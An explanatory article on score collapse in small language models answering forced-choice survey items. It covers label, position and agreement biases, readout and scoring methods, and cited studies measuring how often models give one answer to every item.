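# Prompt-format sensitivity and score collapse in small language models answering forced-choice survey items

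## What happens when a language model answers a survey item, and what is score collapse?

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Researchers in psychology, political science and computer science give these models questionnaires written for people and interpret the scores as measures of a model's personality, values or political position. Some use the models as stand-ins for human respondents. Most of these questionnaires consist of forced-choice items, which the respondent must answer by choosing one option from a fixed list. A Likert item is a forced-choice item in which the respondent rates a statement on an ordered scale, usually with five steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

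Score collapse occurs when a model gives the same rating to every statement. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-item Likert personality inventory, and five of them collapsed in this way. Four of the five had between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts), and the fifth had 30 billion. "Small" here means up to about 14 billion parameters.

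Small models are practical to survey because they cost little to use and run on a researcher's own computer. The low cost matters because a single comparison can take millions of answers. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, collected 10.8 million to compare three ways of presenting a questionnaire. Small models' developers also publish the weights, so a researcher can read the probability of every answer option, whereas a commercial service may return only text. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, limited their study of personality questionnaires to 13 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters because they needed those probabilities.

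### From statement to score

Take the statement "I worry about things", which Meyer and colleagues give as an example of an item measuring neuroticism, the disposition to anxiety and low mood. A researcher writes it into a prompt, the text that the model will read, together with an instruction and a list of labelled options. A typical prompt might run:

> Rate how far you agree with the statement. Reply with one number only.
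> Statement: I worry about things.
> 1 = strongly disagree
> 2 = disagree
> 3 = neither agree nor disagree
> 4 = agree
> 5 = strongly agree

Each option has a label (the symbol 4), a position in the list (fourth) and a meaning ("agree"). These three always go together in this layout, which is much of the reason a collapsed run is hard to interpret.

The researcher also decides what else the model's context contains. Kreutner and colleagues distinguish three formats: single-item presentation, where each question starts a fresh context; sequential presentation, where the questions follow one another in one conversation; and a battery, where the model receives all the questions at once and answers them in one reply. Meyer and colleagues used fresh contexts in their main run, so the five collapsed models had no access to their earlier answers, and copying cannot explain the repetition.

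What a model does with the prompt depends on its training. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may follow a survey question with another survey question. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Khatun and Brown (2024) asked small models whether statements were true, with eight worked examples before each question to show base models the format. Some base models responded by producing more examples. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and answer in a dialogue. Tuning also seems to make models favor particular labels less. In *RBCorr* (2026), tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly over the labels than their base versions did, though the tasks were yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions rather than Likert items. Tuning does not always prevent collapse, since all 56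 models in the personality study were instruction-tuned, including the five that collapsed.

An instruction-tuned model normally receives its messages inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens and role markers that shows where the user's text ends and the reply begins. Tokens are the units of text that models read and write, such as words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks. Templates differ between models, so two models given the same questionnaire receive somewhat different text.

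The model now assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the digits 1 to 5 get 0.02, 0.10, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.03, and the remaining 0.10 goes to tokens that are not permitted answers, such as the first word of an explanation. The readout is the procedure that turns these probabilities into a survey answer. One common readout takes the most probable permitted option, here 3. Another keeps the whole distribution, whose mean over the five options is 3.13. A third lets the model write freely and then searches the text for an answer. The software *R.U.Psycho?* by Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) does this by counting how often each option's number and wording occur in the reply, and it marks a tie as inconclusive.

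Recording only the most probable option discards much of the information in the probabilities. If the probability of 3 fell from 0.55 to 0.35 on the next statement and that of 4 rose to 0.33, the recorded answer would still be 3. A run of identical answers can therefore come from a model whose probabilities change with the statements or from one whose probabilities hardly change.

The last step is scoring. Questionnaires often include reverse-keyed items, where agreement counts against the trait. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. The researcher subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6 so that a higher number always means more neuroticism. A calm person who answers 2 to the first item and 4 to the second then scores 2 on both. The neuroticism score is the average of all the item scores.

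### Three forms of collapse

Score collapse occurs when a model gives the same answer to all or nearly all items, whatever they state. The modal share, the fraction of items that receive the most frequent answer, measures its extent and reaches 1.0 when collapse is complete. Milder insensitivity to wording is much more common. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compared models with human survey respondents and found that every model separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed wording less sharply than people did. One model showed a gap of 0.21 between the two kinds of item, compared with 2.00 for people.

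A model may answer 4 to every item because it favours the symbol 4 (same label), the fourth option in the list (same position) or the answer "agree" (same meaning). Researchers have reported all three biases, most of them well short of complete collapse. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models and found that the answers leaned towards whichever option was labelled A. Kreutner and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, chose the same survey answer more than 20 times as often when it was last in the list as when it was first. Survey methodologists have long called a bias towards agreement "acquiescence", and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the standard definition, the tendency to endorse any assertion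 regardless of its content.

Khatun and Brown's experiment shows that a habit of choosing A or the top line can look identical to a habit of answering "Yes" until the answer options are shuffled. They put 885 statements to 26 models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, with the options A. Yes, B. No, C. Unsure / Depends and D. Prefer not to answer. The items asked for true-or-false judgements, not Likert ratings, but the same problem applies to both. When the most probable letter was taken as the answer, 17 of the 26 models answered mostly or only A. The researchers then shuffled the four answer texts while keeping the letters in place. For 13 of the 17, the answer texts chosen were now scattered over all four options, so these models had been choosing A or the top line. The other four kept answering "Yes" wherever it appeared.

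Even the shuffled run cannot separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position, because A was at the top of the list throughout. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly moved correct answers around under fixed letters, and notes the same limitation. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) shuffled or removed the letters themselves. On factual multiple-choice questions, they traced most of the bias to the letters, with an irregular contribution from position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, still treats the cause as contested. In the personality study, the main run alone cannot show which of the three forms the five constant models belong to, because number, position and meaning coincided on all 300 items.

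### Two things that resemble collapse

Software can ask a model the same item many times and pick at random among the probable answers each time. Uniform answers across these draws differ from score collapse because the model may still answer other items differently. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study that used models to imitate individual survey respondents, one model rated the statement "I don't like changes" 2 in 552 of 560 draws. The imitated respondents therefore differed very little on this item, but the model could be just as regular in answering 5 to the next statement. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), a GPT model was asked whether to travel to a distant store for a discount on a cheap item. It chose to go in all 520 runs, whereas two human samples had split 68 to 32 and 49 to 51. It chose to go in all 520 runs again after the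 researchers reversed the options, so its answer followed the meaning of the options rather than their order. Settings can also make answers uniform, since a readout that always takes the most probable token gives the same answer on every identical repeat, whether or not the model distinguishes between items.

Score collapse can also look like sincere agreement with every item. Khatun and Brown's statements include 142 plain facts, and a model that says "Yes" to anything would get full marks on those alone. Its agreement with the 263 conspiracy claims in the same collection would reveal the problem. Opinion items have no right answers to check against, and if all ten statements in a questionnaire favour the same policy, a convinced supporter would also agree with all ten. The questionnaire can distinguish that supporter from a model that always says "Yes" only if some of its statements conflict.

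Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, used such conflicts to measure what they call agree bias. On a 50-item Likert personality questionnaire, they reverse-scored the answers as above, then subtracted the mean of the reverse-keyed items from the mean of the forward-keyed ones. A respondent with a consistent character should score near 0, and the human average did. A program that always chose 5 would score 5 minus 1, or 4. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 scored 1.5 and GPT-4 scored 0.6, although GPT-4's score was within the ordinary human range, since about one person in nine scored at least as high. Agreement across dozens of opposed statements is hard to read as a point of view, though a single pair of conflicting answers proves little, because people can be outgoing at work and shy at parties.

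### Why a collapsed run still yields a plausible score

A collapsed run contains no missing answers and nothing outside the permitted range, and the scoring formula accepts it like any other. Let the constant answer be *c* and let *p* be the share of reverse-keyed items. The score is then

(1 − *p*) · *c* + *p* · (6 − *c*) = *c* + *p* · (6 − 2*c*).

The statements have dropped out. Only the constant and the answer key remain, and for a questionnaire of ten items the results are these:

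| Constant answer | No reverse-keyed items | Four reverse-keyed | Five reverse-keyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

A model that answers 4 to everything would thus appear to hold the measured view fairly strongly (4.0), hold it slightly (3.2) or lean neither way (3.0), depending on how the items were worded. The same thing happens with real instruments, such as the neuroticism scale in the personality study, which has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items. A constant 4 scores 3.1 on that scale, and every constant answer scores between 2.8 and 3.2. A reader who saw only the 3.1 would think the model had average neuroticism.

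Meyer and colleagues explain this formally by modeling each answer as the sum of the scale midpoint, a trait component that changes sign on reverse-keyed items, a response bias that keeps its sign, and noise. Half the difference between a respondent's mean answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items estimates how far the trait lies from the midpoint. Half the sum of those means, minus the midpoint, estimates the bias. If a model answers 4 to every item on a scale with a midpoint of 3, its trait estimate is exactly 3 and its estimated bias is 1. When the key is balanced, the bias cancels out of the total score, so the model scores 3.0, the same as a respondent with moderate views.

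The same habits can look like political views on a political questionnaire. The Political Compass Test converts answers to 62 four-point Likert items into an economic and a social coordinate. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed its unpublished scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers. They average each model's results over several orders of the options. With this averaging, a model that always takes the first option scores at the exact centre of the compass, whereas one that always agrees can score closer to an edge, because the scoring key attaches a political direction to agreement. They therefore warn against reading a position near the centre as evidence of centrism.

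Cronbach's alpha, the standard index of whether a questionnaire's items measure one thing, can be misleading when models give the same answer to every item. Alpha rises when respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. If one model always answers 2, another always 3 and a third always 4, alpha is 1, its maximum, on a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items. In Meyer and colleagues' data, which covered risk-taking scales and behavioural tasks as well as personality, alpha across the 56 models ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items. Psychologists would normally accept those values as good. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was about zero.

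## How often do small models give the same answer to every item?

In a test that Khatun and Brown published in January 2024, half of 26 small models gave nearly the same answer to every item. The items were true-or-false statements with lettered options. In a 2026 personality study by Meyer and colleagues, which used Likert items, 5 of 56 models (9%) collapsed completely. The difference between these rates does not measure progress over time, because the studies also differed in item type, range of model sizes and how strictly they defined collapse.

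### The early count

Khatun and Brown chose small versions of models that were popular on Hugging Face in December 2023. Ten were base models and 16 had some further training. Every model received each of the 885 statements in five phrasings. Three asked, in slightly different words, whether the statement was true. In the fourth, the user claimed to believe the statement and asked "Do you think I am right?" In the fifth, the user claimed to believe it was false and asked the same question. Each model answered the resulting 4,425 prompts twice, once with the options in a fixed order and once with them shuffled.

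The researchers read the answers in two ways. In one, the model wrote up to 1,000 tokens and a script searched the text for the chosen letter. They checked 1,809 of the script's readings by hand and found 95% of them correct. In the other, they compared the probabilities of the four letters as the first token of the reply and took the highest. With the options in their fixed order, the models divided as follows:

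| Answers | Letter found in the written reply | Most probable first letter |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or only A | 13 models | 17 models |
| Mostly D | 0 | 2 |
| Mostly no usable answer | 6 | 0 |
| Anything else | 7 | 7 |

The first-letter readout always yields an answer, because one of the four letters must have the highest probability. Even the last row includes models that strongly favour particular letters. In the written replies, OpenLLaMA 3B mostly chose B when it answered at all, and BLOOMZ 7B favoured A and D. Only WizardMath 7B and four models built on Mistral 7B wrote reasonably varied answers.

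A model that answered A ("Yes") throughout could not have been judging the statements well, because "Yes" is the right answer to only about a quarter of the prompts. Most of the statements are false. Khatun and Brown put the share of true ones at 5%, but the counts for their separate categories add up to 149 out of 885, or 17%. The fifth phrasing reverses the right answer because the user in it believes the statement is false. Answering "Yes" every time is therefore also contradictory, since it means agreeing both with a user who believes a statement and with a user who rejects it.

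However, when the researchers shuffled the answer texts, they found that 11 of the 13 models that had written A were responding to the letter, or to its fixed position on the top line, rather than to the word "Yes". Eight did so completely and three partly. Only Vicuna 7B and MPT 7B Instruct clearly kept choosing "Yes" wherever it appeared.

The higher count of 17 needs more caution because it rests on the first token of the reply, where many models gave the four answer letters almost no probability. The valid mass, meaning the share of a model's probability that falls on permitted answers, was about zero for 17 of the 26 models. The readout still records the largest of the four negligible probabilities as an answer. Of the 17 models with A as their most probable letter, 13 had a valid mass near zero, and the same 13 followed the letter or the top line after the shuffle. The other four put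 substantial probability on the letters and kept choosing "Yes", so they collapsed onto an answer's meaning rather than its letter or position.

The count of 13 is less open to this objection because the script found the letter in text the model had written. Nine of those 13 also had a valid mass near zero at the first token. Khatun and Brown point out that some models begin with a phrase such as "The answer is" before giving the letter.

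Ten of the 13 were tuned models and three were base models. This split doesn't show that tuning causes collapse, because four of the other base models mostly failed to answer. The base models also had an advantage, because the worked examples in their prompts used every letter at least once. For example, by the first-letter readout, the base version of Llama 2 7B spread its answers over the options while the chat version answered A, but only the base version had examples in its prompt.

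### Newer models

The models in that count date from 2023 or earlier, and the items asked whether statements were true, not how strongly the model agreed on an ordered scale. Meyer and colleagues' Likert inventory is much closer to an ordinary survey. Their 9% counts only models that gave all 300 items the same rating, so a model that chose 4 for 280 items would not count towards it. The figure also includes large models, so it is not a rate for small ones. Other recent studies report on how particular small models behave, although they measure something slightly different from repeated answers.

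In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran models four times through MMLU, a collection of factual questions in 57 subjects with four options each. The right answer was always option (A) in the first run, option (B) in the second, and so on. An unbiased model would be equally accurate in all four runs. A model that always answered (A) would score 100% in the first run and 0% in the others, a gap of 100 percentage points between its best and worst runs.

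The smallest model Li and colleagues tested, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters), had a gap of 15.3 points when it answered directly. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the gap to 56.9 points, more than half the gap of a program that always gives the same letter. With the examples, the model did best when the right answer was (A) and worst when it was (B). Li and colleagues suggest that examples can introduce their own bias, for instance if their right answers are spread unevenly across the letters.

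The modal share cannot be inferred from these gaps. A model might answer correctly on the items it can solve and choose (A) only on the rest, in which case its answers would vary considerably and the gap would still be noticeable. Opinion items have no correct answer to counteract this bias, so it could plausibly affect more of a questionnaire than of a factual test, but this experiment did not include opinion items. The experiment also kept (A) first, so a preference for the letter again cannot be distinguished from a preference for the first position.

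Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on rating scales in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*. They asked human respondents and 11 open models to rate invented people based on short descriptions. In one of the four questionnaires, the respondent plays a landlord and rates how likely they would be to invite an applicant to view a home, from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (likely). The researchers systematically varied the applicants' gender, occupation, family situation and other attributes across 1,024 descriptions, then used a regression to estimate how much each attribute affects the rating.

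For the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, every effect in this questionnaire rounded to 0.00 points. Effects reached 0.06 points in the 8-billion-parameter version of the model and 0.09 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Among people, the largest effect was a penalty of 0.27 points for working as a waiter. The 14-billion-parameter model could have given every applicant nearly the same rating, or its ratings could have varied for reasons unrelated to the applicant. Near-constant ratings are more likely, because many of the tiny effects were statistically significant, which would be hard to achieve if the ratings varied widely.

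Small models can still react strongly to an item's content on the same kind of scale. In another questionnaire, on hiring, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B rated applicants with a college degree 0.79 points higher on a five-point scale, and Qwen3-8B rated registered Republicans 0.44 points lower. In the landlord questionnaire, the same Llama model's ratings never moved by more than 0.10 points. Varied answers on one questionnaire therefore give little assurance that the same model will vary its answers on another.

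### Loss of variation between simulated people

A different failure arises when researchers ask a model to imitate many survey respondents, usually by describing each person's age, job and so on in the prompt. The answers then form a grid with one row for each imitated person and one column for each item:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Person B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
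| Person C | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The three people in this grid have identical answers, so the grid doesn't show any differences between them. With score collapse, each row would instead repeat a single number.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini gave the same answer to the item "I don't like changes" 552 times out of 560. It answered the item 20 times for each of 28 imitated Lithuanian employees. In the full panel of 30 real employees, eight answered 1, 13 answered 2, eight answered 3 and one answered 4. The model's average of 1.99 was close to the human average of 2.07, so comparing averages would not have revealed the problem.

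GPT-5.4-mini's answers varied across the 68 items of the full questionnaire, with a standard deviation of about 0.72 points, compared with 1.19 for real employees. Part of that spread could come from the difference in scales, because 17 of the items have a seven-point scale and the rest a five-point scale. A respondent who always chose the midpoint would answer 4 on the longer scale and 3 on the shorter one, which gives a standard deviation of 0.43. The model's figure is well above that, so it was distinguishing between items, although its answers varied less than the employees' did.

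Without variation between people, a researcher cannot compare managers with other staff or estimate how attitudes differ across a population. Score collapse makes even a single respondent's profile meaningless. A study that questions a model without describing a person for it to answer as has only one row of data, so of the two failures, only collapse across items can affect it.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each respondent's answers to 100 survey questions as a single point, instead of analyzing each question separately. They measured the distance from each simulated person to the nearest real one. To limit the influence of outliers, they took the 95th percentile of these distances, then divided it by the same figure for distances between real people. Another sample of real people would give a ratio near 1. A ratio below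 1 can mean that the simulated people cluster around typical profiles. To check this, the researchers also measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one.

The larger model did not reliably restore the differences between people. On questions from the World Values Survey, the ratio was 0.79 for Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma-4-12B and 0.72 for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The ratios in the opposite direction were 1.20 and 1.28, so both models left many real people without a close counterpart, and the larger model did slightly worse on both measures. On questions from the American National Election Studies, the larger model's answers were again more crowded together (0.85 against 0.94), but it left real people slightly less isolated (1.28 against 1.33).

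### Does collapse fade with size?

Complete collapse seems to occur mainly in small models. Of the five models that gave the same answer to every item in the personality study, four had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Khatun and Brown found a similar pattern over a narrower range of sizes. By the first-letter readout, all four of their models below 4 billion parameters gave mostly one letter, compared with 15 of the 22 models between about 6 and 7 billion.

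Size cannot be the whole explanation. The four Mistral-based models had about 7 billion parameters, like most of the models that collapsed, but they gave varied answers under both readouts. They also had the four highest scores of the 26 models on a general leaderboard of model ability. How well a model has learned to handle this type of question may matter as much as its parameter count, though comparing different model families cannot separate the two.

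The factual tests by Li and colleagues cover a much wider range, from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. The table gives the gap in percentage points between a model's best and worst positions for the right answer, on English questions:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
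| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are substantially less biased. Their results clearly support this between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Above 8 billion, the gap for direct answers does not shrink steadily, and the 235-billion model's gap is almost twice that of the 8-billion model. The instruction "Let's think step by step" made more difference than size did. With it, the smallest model had a smaller gap than the 235-billion model had when answering directly. Most questionnaire studies ask for a single number straight away, so the first column is the most relevant to them.

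Reasoning also helped much less outside English. With the same step-by-step instruction, Qwen3-1.7B had gaps of about 20 points in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Larger models had isolated gaps of similar or greater size, with Qwen3-32B reaching 29.5 points in Arabic and GPT-5.2 reaching 20.8 in Chinese. Researchers who translate an English questionnaire may therefore need to recheck even a large model that was stable on the original.

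Some rating-scale results don't fit a size trend. The fifth constant model in the personality study had 30 billion parameters, and Qwen3-14B's landlord ratings were flatter than those of both the smaller and the larger Qwen3 model. Large commercial models can also come close to collapse under some instructions. In pilot runs for *Plausible but Not Valid*, several models tended to answer 3 on the five-point scales. The researchers then added an instruction to use the full range and ignore how an answer might look to others.

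Even with that instruction, the models still favored the midpoint of the scale. Real employees chose it for about 21% of items, while Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's large models, chose it for about 48%. The model's remaining answers varied with the items.

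## Why does a model settle on one answer whatever the item says?

A model repeats one answer when its standing preference for that answer is stronger than the effect of any statement. This happens when the preference is unusually strong or the statements' effects are unusually weak. A strong preference may only be hiding recoverable differences between those effects, but if the effects are weak, there is little to recover.

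### An additive model

A language model first computes one number, a logit, for each token. The software then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum, which gives the probabilities. The token with the highest logit is therefore the most probable. As an illustration, suppose that the logit of option *k* on item *i* has two parts:

logit(*i*, *k*) = *m*(*i*, *k*) + *b*(*k*)

The content term *m*(*i*, *k*) is how much the statement supports the option. The term *b*(*k*) is a preference for the option's label or position, and it is the same for every item.

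On a hypothetical five-step scale, *b* is 2.0 for "3" and 0 for the other options. Item A's statement adds 1.2 to "4", item B's statement adds 1.2 to "2", and all other content terms are 0.

| Option | Logit, item A | Probability, item A | Logit, item B | Probability, item B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.54 | 2.0 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.07 |
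| 5 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |

The most probable answer is 3 on both items, but the probability-weighted means are 3.17 and 2.83, so the two statements still affect the answer probabilities differently. Without the preference for "3", the means would be 3.32 and 2.68. The preference shrinks the gap between the means from 0.63 to 0.34.

If the statements added only 0.05 instead of 1.2, the means would be 3.004 and 2.996. If the content terms were exactly zero, both means would be 3, and subtracting *b* could not recover any answers because the scores would contain no information about the items.

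The model may also explain why a small change to the prompt can have a large effect. If *b* for "3" fell from 2.0 to 1.0, the top answers would become 4 and 2, even though the content terms had not changed. If the preference of 2.0 moved from "3" to "4", the language model would answer 4 to both items instead of 3.

A constant 3 can appear even without any preference, because some researchers round the mean to the nearest whole number instead of taking the most probable option. With *b* at zero, the means of 3.32 and 2.68 both round to 3, while the most probable answers are 4 and 2.

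Even with exact probabilities, *m* and *b* cannot be separated if every statement supports "agree" equally, so a questionnaire needs conflicting statements here too. In a fixed layout, *b* also combines any preferences the model has for an option's label, position and meaning.

Zheng and colleagues used a very similar model for factual multiple-choice questions. They assumed that the probability of a label is proportional to the product of a prior preference for the label and a belief about the option's text. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum like the one above. They also assumed that neither the prior nor the belief depends on the order of the option texts.

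Two of their results support dividing an answer this way. The estimated prior was about the same whether they used 2% or 20% of the questions, and it carried over reasonably well to other subjects, so *b* seems roughly constant across items. When they removed the prior, the answers that changed were usually ones where the model had low confidence, and the new answer had typically been among its top two. This would be expected if a standing preference decides the answer mainly when the content only weakly favors any option. The questions all had right answers, though, and the split may work less well for opinions.

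### Preferences for a label or a position

On factual questions, the preference usually changes some of the model's answers but doesn't determine all of them. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-30B, a base model, 1,000 questions from the MMLU test, with the right answer under each letter 250 times. The model chose A for 34.6% of them and D for 15.8%. Its accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when the researchers placed every right answer under A, and fell to 41.2% when they placed every right answer under D.

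A study of 20 models traced most of their bias toward particular answers to the option letters, by shuffling the letters in one test and removing them in another. A shuffled list might run B, D, A, C, so a model that simply favoured the top line would no longer favour any particular letter. The study measured bias by grouping questions by the letter of the right answer, computing the model's accuracy on each group, and taking the standard deviation of those accuracies.

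For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points in the normal layout, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. Replacing the letters with the digits 1 to 4, the labels that most Likert scales use, reduced it only to 3.8.

Removing the letters also changed how the researchers read the models' answers, which could explain some of the drop. GPT-3.5-turbo had to write out the whole answer, and for the open models the researchers compared the probabilities of the full option texts. Shuffling the letters avoids this problem, but it makes the list look odd and lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy by about three points.

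Position also mattered, but its effect was inconsistent across models. Without option letters, the bias nearly disappeared in Llama-13B but remained pronounced in Llama-30B. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, it grew slightly on two of the three tests. The researchers suggest that preferences for a label and a position can partly cancel each other. If so, a model could look unbiased in the standard layout but show a clear bias when the layout changes.

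In later work on a different task, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026, *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*) had ten language models write multiple-choice questions instead of answering them. The models put the right answer first more often without option labels than with them, so labels can reduce a position preference. The researchers could also predict the right answer's position better than chance from a model's internal state while it was still writing the question. Adding a fixed vector to that state in Llama-3.2-3B moved the right answer from A to B in just over 22% of cases at the most responsive layer. A position preference can therefore exist before any label appears, at least when the model writes the options itself.

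A model's preference for one letter does not seem to depend only on how often that letter is the right answer in its training data. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern among Llama models of different sizes trained on the same data. Worked examples could also reverse a preference. Llama-30B avoided C without examples and favoured it after five. The researchers suspect that a model's size and training settings interact with the data, which would make the favoured label hard to predict without testing the model.

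### Failure to link a label to its meaning

To express agreement by answering "4", a model has to process the statement and then find the symbol that stands for agreement. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats these as two stages of multiple-choice answering, a decision followed by "binding" the decision to a symbol. If binding fails, the statement's content will have little effect on the label scores, even if the model processed the statement correctly.

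Binding is harder because "4" may mean "agree" in one questionnaire and "disagree" in another. The model cannot rely on a link stored in its weights and must work out the meaning from each prompt.

Researchers have identified some of the parts of the model involved. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, focusing on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. One group, which the paper calls "Correct Letter" heads, attends from the end of the prompt to the label of the correct option and makes that label more probable. These heads appear to rely on two signals, a fairly general one for "the Nth item in a list" and a more specific one for the label's identity. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that the heads' behaviour does not fully carry over to labels other than A,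 B, C and D.

These findings fit a hypothesis that *When Models Decide and When They Bind* also discusses, that the model first finds the position of its answer in the list and then looks up the label at that position. If so, a bias in finding the position would show up as a position preference, and a bias in looking up the label as a label preference. A model that cannot complete the second step would have to fall back on whichever label it already tends to produce.

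*Answer, Assemble, Ace* lists label bias as one reason why a model may fail to bind symbols correctly. It cites Li and Gao, who studied GPT-2, an early family of small models that tend to choose A when the prompt contains no examples. They looked for the source of this bias in the multilayer perceptrons, the layers that process each token separately. However, the experiments in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* itself concern models that are good at multiple choice, and Chinchilla is far larger than the models that usually collapse. Using these circuits to explain why a small model answers 3 throughout a Likert questionnaire is therefore an inference.

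The behaviour of small models is compatible with a failure to connect letters with answer texts. In Khatun and Brown's true-or-false test, most of the models that answered A kept choosing that letter or the top line after the answer texts had moved. Such a failure would produce that result, but so would a preference for A strong enough to override a working connection.

### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

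A model may link every label to its meaning and still favour one meaning. People tend to agree with survey statements, so models trained on human text might do the same. Daniel Braun tested this in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* by asking five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, yes-or-no questions about legal texts.

Braun phrased each question in several ways. The neutral version offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, all five models rejected the first option more often when they had to say "no" than when they could choose the second option by name. The increase for the plain yes-or-no question ranged from 31% to 203%. Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no" whether it signals agreement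 or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

The evidence for the "disagree" wording is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means the clause is valid, but Braun compares the number of these answers with the number of neutral answers for "void". Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option for 2,915 of the 3,394 neutral English questions, so a consistent model would have answered "no" to the "disagree" version 2,915 times, but it did so 1,390 times. The other four models also answered "no" less often than their neutral answers imply.

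Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" versions directly avoids the neutral question, which may have its own bias because the same option always came first. A consistent model would say "no" to exactly one of the two versions, so its two shares of "no" would add up to 100%. A sum below 100% indicates a lean towards "yes". Braun's counts for English give the following shares, with sums calculated before rounding:

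| Model | "No" to "Do you agree…?" | "No" to "Do you disagree…?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 41% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 58% | 22% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 25% | 47% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62% | 8% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 43% | 102% |

By this measure, four of the models are biased towards "yes" and GPT-4o has almost no bias. The answers clearly contradict each other, but the direction of the bias depends on which comparison is used.

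The tendency to settle on one answer also depends on the model. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models questions such as whether someone who "must be at the party" will probably be there. They balanced the questions with versions that reverse the right answer, for instance by changing "Is it true that" to "Is it false that". Each model's score was its accuracy where "yes" was right minus its accuracy where "no" was right, so a model that always says "yes" scores +1 and one that always says "no" scores −1.

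Within one family of models, the sign changed repeatedly with size:

| Model | Bias (+1 always "yes", −1 always "no") |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +0.84 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.28 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.17 |

The smallest of these models, Qwen3-0.6B, was close to collapse. On questions without negation, it answered "yes" to 99.7% of the valid inferences and 97% of the invalid ones. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model need a little caution, because the researchers restricted its output to the two permitted words after it often gave neither.

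Llama-3.1-8B had almost no bias, with a score of +0.03, but its accuracy was between 44% and 54% on every type of question, and about 14% of its answers were unusable. In the additive model, both *b* and *m* seem to be near zero. A language model like this would give varied answers that have almost nothing to do with the questions, so a check for repeated answers would miss the problem.

### Misreading reverse-keyed statements

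A model can also agree with contradictory statements because it misses a negation. The content term then pushes the answer in the wrong direction on reverse-keyed items, rather than being weak. *Probable but Not Valid* reports this problem in "decision models", a new type of model that returns a probability for every point of a rating scale instead of writing text. Fourteen of these models answered a Lithuanian workplace questionnaire, mostly five-point Likert items, as 100 real employees might.

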